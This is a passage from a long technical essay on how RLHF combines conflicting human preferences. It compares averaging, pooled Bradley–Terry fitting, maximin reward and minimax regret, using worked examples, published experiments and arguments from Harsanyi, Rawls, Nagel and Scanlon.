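The trouble comes from the S-shape of the logistic curve. Small differences in reward change people's choices roughly in proportion, but larger differences have less and less additional effect, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. Aouad and colleagues study a reward model that is linear in an answer's features, when those features follow a bell curve. They show that the pooled fit is then a weighted average of individuals' preferences, and that the logistic curve's shape gives the least weight to the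 people who choose most consistently. Under their assumptions, this weight falls only about as fast as the strength of preference rises, so a person's influence levels off and never reaches zero. This contradicts their statement that the fit ignores the most certain people altogether in the limit.

To fix this, they propose fitting only which option each majority prefers and ignoring the majority's size. This ranks options correctly by average reward if individual rewards are spread symmetrically around their mean. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry fails when a few people care a great deal and many care a little, which is the case that matters for minorities.

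Asking each annotator more questions is another way out. (Two comparisons per person can be enough to recover groups, under conditions that belong with the question of who counts as a group.)

### The case for averaging

The best-known argument for making average reward the goal is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a planner who has to choose for everyone, and lotteries such as a 50% chance of x and a 50% chance of y. Harsanyi assumed that:

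- each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes;
- the planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of the planner's own;
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. The third premise makes the planner's utility depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the planner's. A function that behaves this way for every mixture must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive if the planner also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

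*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later proofs avoid. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the unanimity condition still leave the planner close to a weighted sum. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem as their reason for considering only such sums in AI training. Aouad and colleagues cite it to defend the population average.

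The theorem doesn't establish that the weights should be equal, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out. It also doesn't supply a common unit. Multiplying all of B's rewards by ten leaves B's ranking of every lottery unchanged, but in the original 70/30 example it would make averaging choose z instead of x. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several established versions of utilitarianism differ only in the unit they use to compare people. A developer who averages Bradley–Terry rewards has also picked a unit, because those rewards are scaled by how consistently people choose.

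Minimax regret conflicts with the second premise. In the worked example, it ranks the mixture of 20% x and 80% y above both x and y. A planner who maximises expected utility can't rank a mixture above both of the options in it, because the mixture's value is an average of theirs. Anyone who defends minimax regret must therefore deny that a planner should always maximise expected utility.

That is a respectable position. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin may be better than simply giving it to either of them. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Diamond's paper in a debate about distribution that has continued ever since. (Harsanyi, for his part, went on to attack the maximin rule.)

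Shirali and colleagues offer a different argument for averaging. Choices reveal each group's rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible rule should rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that if a rule scores an answer using only the groups' rewards for that answer, it must be a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes maximin reward but not minimax regret, which also uses each group's reward for its favourite answer, so the constant cancels.

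### How far can training fall short of the best average?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put an upper limit on the damage. They scale everyone's rewards from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward multiplied by a number η. (They call this number β, but β in the RLHF and DPO formulas above sets the penalty for drift.) The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At η = 4.6, someone choosing between answers with rewards 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

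The distortion of a training method is the highest average reward that any policy could reach, divided by the average reward of the policy that the method produces, in the worst possible population. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

Nash learning achieves this. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda-like training without a drift penalty has a distortion of at most D². They also prove that for large η its distortion is at least about η, which is twice the Nash figure.

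| η | Chance of picking the best answer over the worst | Nash learning's distortion | Upper limit for Borda-like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices carry less information about strength of preference.

The figure of 2.3 comes from a constructed population with two groups. A small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values that answer at 0 and all others at some tiny amount. At η = 4.6, when two answers differ only slightly in reward, each hundredth of a point moves a person's choice probability by 1.15 percentage points. At that rate, a full point would move it by 115 percentage points, but the actual move is only 49 points, from 50% to 99%. If the groups are sized so that every comparison comes out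 at 50–50, the minority's answer has 115 ÷ 49 ≈ 2.3 times the average reward of any other answer, yet they all look the same in the comparison data.

RLHF's worst case gets much worse when training limits how far the model can drift from the reference model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. This growth arises when the answers in the comparison data differ greatly from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues describe a dataset in which most comparisons involve an answer that the model almost never produces. The fitted reward model then scores the model's two realistic answers by how often people prefer each to that third one, and can rank the two in the wrong order.

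In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to this exponential result with a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and focus on the same mismatch. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Developers have less reason to worry about the exponential case if they collect comparisons between the model's own typical answers, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how good RLHF's guarantee is when the two distributions match exactly.

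### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own score. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate scores from an answer's features, and improving one score changes others. As a result, a model that is linear in fixed features can rank answer b above answer a even though every annotator prefers a. Halpern and colleagues describe this result, which Ge and colleagues proved in 2024.

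Suppose, for example, that 70% of people like detail, 30% dislike it, and everybody likes courtesy a little. In one common type of comparison, the first answer has one more unit of detail than the second, and 70% choose it. In another, the first answer has two more units of detail and one more of courtesy. The same 70% choose it, because the other 30% dislike detail more than they like courtesy.

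The one-unit comparisons lead a linear model to score each unit of detail at 0.85 points, so two units should score 1.7 points and win 84% of choices. They still win only 70%, and the model can match that figure only by giving courtesy a score of −0.85. The model therefore learns to penalise a quality that everyone likes, unless the data also contain enough comparisons that differ only in courtesy.

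Developers now usually train the whole network, which is far more flexible than the reward model in the proof, though Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 extension to richer reward models. Unanimity is also rare. The practical worry is that disagreement about one quality can corrupt what the model learns about another.

### What happens to a minority?

The table below gives the smaller group's regret in the worked example, without a drift penalty, for the original 70/30 population and the 45/55 one.

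| Rule | B's regret when B is 30% | A's regret when A is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4 | 0 |
| Pooled fit (Borda) | 4 | 7 |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | 4 | 3 |
| Nash learning | 4 | 3 |
| Maximin reward | 0 | 7 |
| Minimax regret | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Averaging protects a minority that cares strongly enough, but pooled training may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. Averaging would keep the information because the harm to those students outweighs the majority's small gain.

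They also tested a conflict in real data, using a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators were instructed to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4% and the pooled model in 25%. Pooling produced a compromise that matched neither set of instructions, and a developer who cared about safety would probably reject it.

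Even the best guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to each group within it. Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from people's real ratings of four coffees and trained on one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of the reward it would have got from the best fixed policy for that group. A method that can serve different groups different coffees reduced this distortion to 1.08.

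Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested pooling on 60 simulated raters. They programmed 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed and 20 technical, and generated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model predicted held-out raters' choices with 46.9% accuracy overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate model on each, overall accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

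Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that the majority dominated the pooled model, but their three groups were the same size, so there was no majority. The pooled model also predicted choices slightly less accurately than chance, so it seems to have learned almost nothing that carried over to new raters. The accuracy gap between groups is uncertain too, because the test set contained only about 80 comparisons per group, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of five or six percentage points.

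The improvement from separate models is too large to be luck, so the simulation shows that one simple reward model can fail badly when tastes conflict. It can't show how often real annotators conflict in this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated raters to conflict. They also didn't train a chatbot with the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

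## Why count a group's loss rather than its reward?

Preference data show how much better a group finds one answer than another, but not how well off the group is with either. A developer can therefore estimate what each group loses under a model, but needs more information to tell which group has the lowest reward. Counting losses also prevents a group that gets a low reward from every model from deciding the outcome for everyone. The main objection to counting losses is that it favours groups with a lot to lose.

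Maximin reward is still the better-known way to protect the worst-served group, and researchers have built several training methods around it.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one reward model can't fit groups that disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators pick the first of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 30% of the time. Pooling their choices gives a rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which is 12 points from the majority's rate and 48 points from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled rate differs from each group's rate by the gap between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share of annotators.

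For linear reward models, this error implies a lower bound on each group's "alignment gap", which is the group's regret under the pooled policy with the drift penalty included. The bound is larger for smaller or more distinctive groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the problem in terms of regret but propose a remedy that uses only reward. They call their theorem an impossibility result for single-reward training, but a similar limit applies to their own method, because if two groups have different best policies, any single policy leaves at least one of them with some regret.

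Their method first builds a reward model for each group. It starts with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups and assigns each annotator to the model that makes that person's choices most probable. It then refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The policy training that follows aims to

maximise over π: min_k u_k(π) − β × KL(π, reference model)

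At each step, the algorithm works out every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and adjusts the policy to raise it. (The adjustment uses proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.)

In a small experiment, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% liked positive reviews and 20% liked short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about sentiment, so short, positive reviews suited both groups. The experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when the same reviews could satisfy everyone.

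A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing annotators who had one of two opposed preferences. When the two groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. With a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's. The researchers then trained chatbots on three such pairs of preferences, and GPT-4 judged how often each chatbot's answers beat the original model's:

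| Win rate (%) | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, ten A to one B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is impressive, but the middle row is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained on equal numbers of both kinds of annotator. It beats the middle row in all six columns, usually by one to three points, but with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The researchers also didn't try averaging the two group reward models, so any real advantage could come from modelling the groups separately rather than from the rule used to combine them.

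### Worst-group training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), adapt the idea to DPO. Because DPO trains no reward model, they measure how well a policy serves a group by the group's DPO loss, which is high when the policy gives a low probability to the choices the group's annotators made. Training minimises the largest group loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and takes larger training steps on groups with larger weights.

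Ramesh and colleagues also state in each prompt which group the user belongs to. The model can therefore give each group a different answer, so pleasing one group need not hurt another. They prove that, with this label in the prompt, the policy with the highest worst-group score is the ordinary best policy. The weights then only have to balance uneven data and the model's limited capacity.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with the model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they counted the country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. Over five training runs, the group-weighted version reduced the largest loss of any country and ordered more of the worst-served country's pairs correctly. Most of the weight went to the two countries whose choices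 the starting model had predicted least accurately. They warn that the method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it may lower average performance.

In simulations with two groups, the method also beat a simpler correction that gives small groups extra weight. One of the scores used was worst-group regret, the largest gap for any group between the true reward of the best answer and that of the answer the trained model rated highest. The training itself, however, minimised a loss.

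### What happens when the minority is very small?

Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from every group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only once the minority supplied roughly 20% of the data.

The alternative method assumes that all groups care about the same few features of an answer, but to different degrees. It learns the features from everybody's choices, then a set of weights for each group. It trains the policy as MaxMin-RLHF does, except that it subtracts an allowance for uncertainty in the estimated rewards.

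The table gives the minority's average score in two experiments. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted mainly positive ones. In the second, on school maths problems, the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted explanations given through guiding questions.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
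|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Maximin training on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. Sharing features clearly helped on reviews and helped with small minorities on maths. Mukherjee and colleagues write that their method "again dominates" on maths, but MaxMin-RLHF did better when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data. Its maths score was also lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that luck in training matters more than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004 imply.

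The method's theoretical error bound is too strong to be right. It shrinks as the whole dataset grows and is the same for every group, however little data the group supplied. But a group's own weights have to be estimated from its own choices, and a group with one comparison could have almost any weights.

All three methods define the worst-served group as the one with the lowest reward or the highest loss. More data and better estimation make those figures more accurate, but the group with the worst figure may still not be the one the model treats worst.

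### The group that is hard to please

In the worked example, maximin reward picks B's favourite answer because even that answer gives B less reward than A gets from its worst one. The rule will always pick the favourite answer of a group whose best reward is below every other group's worst.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* gives a close equivalent in machine learning, with two sources of data. The noise-free source always produces 0.1, and the noisy one is a coin toss that produces 0 or 1. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for both sources, and the loss is the squared error.

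| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, coin | Regret, constant source | Regret, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimising the largest loss selects an estimate of 0.6, which, compared with 0.3, lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, because regret excludes the 0.25 of loss that a fair coin produces under any estimate.

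*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) works out when minimising the largest loss in linear regression fits one group and ignores the other. Suppose that the best-fitting line has a slope of 4 in one group and 2 in another, and that the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a shared slope of θ, each group's loss is the squared distance between θ and the group's own slope, plus the group's noise variance. If the noise variance is 0 in the first group and 5 in the second, minimising the largest loss gives a slope of exactly 2, which is the noisy group's own best slope. Minimising the largest regret gives 3, however noisy either group is.

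Counting each group's gain over a common baseline doesn't avoid the problem. If the baseline is a flat line, the second group gains less than the first from every positive slope, so maximising the smallest gain again gives a slope of 2. As Mo and colleagues point out, a group whose own best line is flat would keep everyone at the baseline.

Worst-group DPO loss has the same weakness. Suppose that A picks its preferred answer 90% of the time and B picks its own 60% of the time, and that the prompt states the user's group. Even a policy that predicts both rates exactly has an average loss of 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B, because B's individual choices are harder to predict. Now suppose the policy is right about B but predicts that A will pick its favourite only 52% of the time. A's loss rises to 0.66, which is still below B's, so correcting this large mistake wouldn't reduce the largest loss.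 Regret would detect the mistake, because A's loss is twice what it could be. (The five-country test largely avoids this problem, because the researchers recorded the most popular answer as the winner every time.)

Regret can also lead to worse choices. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with three models and two sources, shown here with a small difference in the first source set at 0.01:

| Model | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Regret, source 1 | Regret, source 2 |
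|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimising the largest regret selects f2, and minimising the largest loss selects f3. Agarwal and Zhang think f3 is arguably the right choice. That seems right, because f3 does 0.5 better than f2 on source 2 and only 0.01 worse on source 1.

But the same mistake can happen without the subtraction. If source 2 had no unavoidable loss, its losses would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and minimising the largest loss would also select f2. Any rule that considers only the largest figure will impose a large loss on one group to spare another a tiny one. Randomising also avoids the mistake in this example. A policy that behaves like f1 46% of the time and like f3 the rest has a regret of about 0.28 on each source, so it beats f2 on both.

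### Which comparisons can the data support?

The economist Amartya Sen, whose *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* is the source that Chakraborty and colleagues give for their egalitarian rule, sorted such rules by the comparisons between people that they require. One way to find out what a rule requires is to change one group's rewards and see whether the choice changes. If it does, and the available evidence can't distinguish the old rewards from the new ones, the choice depends on something the developer doesn't know. The table applies two such changes to the worked example:

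| | Averaging | Maximin reward | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | x | z | y |
| Add 10 to all of B's rewards | x | y | y |
| Multiply all of B's rewards by 4 | y | y | z |

Adding 10 to B's rewards makes them 12, 14 and 16. The lowest reward in either group is then 12 for x, 14 for y and 13 for z, so maximin switches from z to y. B's regrets are still 4, 2 and 0, so the regret rule's choice doesn't change. Multiplying B's rewards by 4 raises its regrets to 16, 8 and 0, and the regret rule then chooses z, where the worst-group regret is A's loss of 7. If the model may randomise, the regret rule's mixture stays at 20% x and 80% y after adding 10, but becomes about 58% y and 42% z after multiplying by 4.

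In Sen's terms, averaging and minimax regret compare differences in reward across groups, while maximin reward compares levels. Any rule has to make some comparison between people. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of mild conditions, and Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help unless those feelings can be compared between people.

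People's choices between responses don't reveal the absolute level of reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A group's average reward over a thousand prompts therefore includes a thousand arbitrary constants.

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, and MaxMin-RLHF compares them across groups. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices identify each group's reward only up to a constant, but reply that assuming a linear reward makes comparisons between groups well defined. It does so only by convention, because a linear model gives a reward of zero to an answer whose features are all zero, and there's no reason to think that such an answer would leave two groups equally well off.

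This problem also affects their theory. One of their lemmas identifies the lowest-reward group as the one whose best policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability most evenly over the possible answers. But adding 20 to B's rewards in the worked example gives A the lower reward for every answer without changing either group's best policy. The lemma therefore can't hold for all rewards. Where it does hold, maximin reward gives priority to the group closest to indifference.

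Regret is what maximin becomes if the developer puts each group's zero at the reward of its own best policy. Every other policy then scores minus the group's regret, so raising the lowest score is the same as reducing the largest regret. The DPO formula uses this zero automatically. Without its prompt-only term, it gives group k a reward of β log(π_k* ÷ reference model), so the group's score under any policy π, after the drift penalty, is

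−β × KL(π, π_k*)

A group's score is zero when π is the group's best policy and negative otherwise. A developer who applied maximin to these scores would minimise the largest alignment gap.

Regret is harder to use in practice because the developer has to know the best value each group could attain. Zhang and colleagues note that this value is typically unknown, so the developer has to estimate it during training. If the estimate for a group is too low, the group's regret will look smaller than it is.

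### How consistency becomes the unit

Multiplying a group's rewards by 4 changes the predicted choices, so the data determine a scale, but that scale measures how consistently the group chooses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) gives the simplest form of the relationship. If a group chooses one answer over another with probability p, the gap in reward is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The gap is 0.41 for a group that chooses the same way 60% of the time and 2.20 for one that does so 90% of the time. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a website where volunteers compare videos, interprets one point as making a video e (about 2.7) times more likely to be rated better.

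The unit used to measure regret can matter a lot. Suppose group A prefers x to y 90% of the time and group B prefers y to x 60% of the time. Measured in log-odds, the strength of preference is 2.20 for A and 0.41 for B, so equalising their regrets means giving x with probability 2.20 ÷ (2.20 + 0.41), or 84%. If B preferred y 90% of the time, the model would give each answer half the time.

An 84% share for x is reasonable if B's choices are less consistent because B cares less. But there are other possible explanations:

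- B's annotators may be hurried or less skilled. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) represents an annotator's ability as a number that multiplies the difference in reward. Halving everyone's ability and doubling the rewards would produce the same choices. If rewards have a standard deviation of one point and the multiplier is 1, annotators label only about 67.5% of pairs correctly.
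- B's members may disagree with each other. If 60% of them always want y and 40% always want x, the group's gap is 0.41 even though every member has a firm preference.
- B's annotators may be choosing partly by habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a fitted reward can absorb defaults, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. A strong enough default reverses the ranking that people would give if they thought about it.

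Asking for ratings instead of choices doesn't automatically provide a common unit. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes two people using the same 0-to-100 scale, one scoring between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. Fixed reference points might help in machine translation, where everyone can see the same correct and incorrect translations. They are harder to find for questions about religion or immigration, where groups may disagree about which answer is correct.

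Another option is to discard the unit of reward. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a model to balance objectives such as helpfulness and humour, and concentrate training on the trade-offs that it handles worst. They replace each reward with its approximate rank among the answers in the same batch, because objectives with numerically larger rewards would otherwise dominate the search for those trade-offs. Rescaling the rewards by their minimum and maximum gave similar results. Groups of people might be harder to balance this way, because ranks leave out how much better the top answer is, so a group that barely cares would count as much as one that cares intensely.

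Ratios have the opposite weakness to differences. Brodkey and colleagues use "distortion", a group's best reward divided by its actual reward. It stays the same if B's rewards are multiplied by 4, but changes if 10 is added to each. Neither change affects relative improvement, the share of a group's possible gain over a baseline that a policy delivers.

### Does regret reward expensive tastes?

Suppose group A comes to like a fourth answer, w, which is blunt enough to be rude. A values it at 25 and B at −10. A's regret for each of the old answers rises by five, to 5 for x, 8 for y and 12 for z. B's regrets for them are still 4, 2 and 0, and its regret for w is 16. If the model has to give a single answer, minimax regret now picks x instead of y. B's reward falls from 4 to 2 because A prefers an answer that the model doesn't give. Averaging and maximin reward make the same choices as before.

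This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of expensive tastes. Arrow, in a 1973 article on John Rawls's theory of justice, imagined someone who is desperate without plovers' eggs and vintage claret, and asked whether society should give that person more than someone content with plain food. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that people who deliberately cultivate such tastes have no claim to extra resources. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people who didn't choose their expensive tastes, and can't easily get rid of them, may have a fair claim to compensation.

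Their dispute was about making people equally well off, so it's at least as much of a problem for maximin reward as for minimax regret, because maximin reward would give priority to the person who is miserable without claret. The two rules differ over someone who is happy with plain food but would be ecstatic with claret. Given plain food, that person has a high reward and a high regret, and only minimax regret gives them priority.

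A developer can limit the damage by excluding answers it would never allow from the benchmark. If it would never let its model be rude, w shouldn't count towards A's best reward, and the rule chooses y again. The drift penalty also helps, because it reduces the value of answers that the reference model almost never gives. Neither measure helps when a group prefers something permissible that makes everyone else worse off.

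Preference data can also easily exaggerate how much a group has at stake. A group that picks its favourite 99% of the time has a reward gap of 4.6, which rises to 6.9 at 99.9%. Annotators who always follow a mild preference therefore appear to have a great deal at stake. People who understood the rule could exploit this by never choosing the other side's answer, even when they liked it.

Some large losses do deserve priority, as Cohen's reply suggests. A blind person may lose a great deal from a model that constantly uses tables their screen reader can't handle, and so may someone who reads English as a third language and gets long, idiomatic answers. But a need and a cultivated taste can produce the same regret figure, so someone has to decide which losses count.

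The reverse problem seems to me at least as serious, because a low ceiling isn't always a fact about the people who have it.

If the reference model learned from very little text in some language, even the best reachable policy will answer that language's speakers badly, yet a model that follows this policy has zero regret for them. The subtraction treats a failure of earlier training as if the group were inherently harder to serve.

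Rates of correct answers would reveal the problem, because zero means the same thing for everyone. Speakers of that language might get 60% correct answers while other users get 95%. Applying maximin to those rates wouldn't necessarily help, though. If no available policy can get the speakers above 60%, maximin allows almost any drop in other users' rates to gain the last fraction of a point, even though the speakers need a better reference model.

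## Should the largest complaint be answered first?

Minimax regret resembles moral theories that justify a choice to whoever has the strongest complaint against it. But philosophers who defend such theories don't measure complaints by loss alone, and several also consider how many people are affected. A group's complaint is also weak if its favourite policy would impose larger losses on others, or if it favours that policy out of prejudice or error. So the complaint of the group with the largest regret should not always be answered first.

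### What did Rawls propose?

The best-known case for putting the worst-off first is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

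Rawls's difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, the major institutions that assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. It measures advantage in "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls chose these because people with very different aims need them and the public can check who has them without asking how satisfied anyone feels.

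Neither maximin reward nor minimax regret is Rawls's difference principle, since both measure satisfied preferences rather than primary goods. A user who wanted caution and got bluntness isn't obviously short of any primary good. Philosophers also disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), some include only institutions with the power of legal coercion. If a widely used chatbot belongs, applying the difference principle would mean examining its effects on people's opportunities and incomes. That could reveal a disadvantage where regret is zero, for example among speakers of a neglected language who rely on the model for schoolwork or job applications.

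### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem supports averaging, attacked the difference principle with a series of examples. In one, from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975), two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The drug would restore the first to full health and give the second, who has terminal cancer, several more months. Maximin gives it to the second patient, who is worse off. In another example, a society can either teach advanced mathematics to an exceptionally gifted student or give someone with a severe learning disability training that would help only trivially. Maximin requires the training. Under this rule, any gain to the worst-off person, however small, overrides any loss to anyone else.

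Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was meant for large institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples apply at any scale, because a country must also decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill.

Minimax regret gives the answer Harsanyi wanted in both examples. The first patient stands to lose decades of life and the second only months, and the student stands to lose far more than the person who would get the training.

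Another of his examples counts against both rules. Someone can take a dull job in New York or fly to Chicago for an excellent one, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. If the person must simply pick one job, minimax regret gives the same answer, because dying is a greater loss than missing a good job. Both rules ignore the probability of each outcome, so when they are applied to groups of people instead of outcomes, they ignore the size of each group.

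Harsanyi proposed that people behind the veil of ignorance should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to choose the option with the highest average utility. He argued that someone who uses maximin acts as if they were certain to be the worst-off person. A milder version of this objection applies to minimax regret. In the worked example, someone who uses it acts as if they had a 40% chance of belonging to group A, regardless of A's actual share of the population.

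Rawls thought that choices based on maximin would be easier to justify to other people. Harsanyi thought they would be harder to justify, because everyone except the worst-off would have a "legitimate complaint" about an arrangement that gave the worst-off undue priority. Other philosophers based a theory on such complaints.

### What makes a complaint strong?

One of them was Thomas Nagel. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, he suggests looking at each option from each person's point of view and choosing the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". If unacceptability means regret, this is the minimax-regret rule.

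But Nagel also cares how badly off a person is. He imagines a parent choosing between a city, where a child with a painful disability could get special treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would be much happier. The healthy child has more at stake. With some illustrative numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Healthy child's welfare | Disabled child's welfare | Healthy child's regret | Disabled child's regret |
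|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| City | 60 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

Under minimax regret the family moves to the suburb, and under maximin it moves to the city. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh this. He thinks the disabled child's need would be just as urgent if the family had a second healthy child.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in a 1982 essay, holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone can reasonably reject a rule depends on how badly off it would leave them, how much better they would do under an alternative, and how much that alternative would burden others. Lange (2016) explains in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims* that rival views can agree that a distribution must be justifiable to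 each affected person separately but disagree about what makes a person's claim strong.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) treats a claim as stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Neither factor has absolute priority, so a large loss to someone moderately well off can outrank a small loss to someone badly off. Voorhoeve therefore denies that comparing one person's claim with another's leads to maximin. Minimax regret uses only the first factor. To include the second, a developer would need evidence beyond preference data, such as information about disability or income.

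In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin treats complaints as comparisons with other people. A badly off person's complaint might be their shortfall from the average, from the best-off person, or from everyone who is better off. In the worked example, B falls 18 points short of A under x, 13 under y and 7 under z, so minimising B's shortfall selects z, as maximin does. This kind of complaint also depends on absolute levels of reward.

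### Is falling short of your best outcome a complaint?

A group can have a large regret even if its favourite outcome would be terrible for everyone else. Scanlon would let others answer its complaint by pointing to what they would lose. The difference affects the worked example. Here are the two groups' losses when only two of the three answers are compared at a time:

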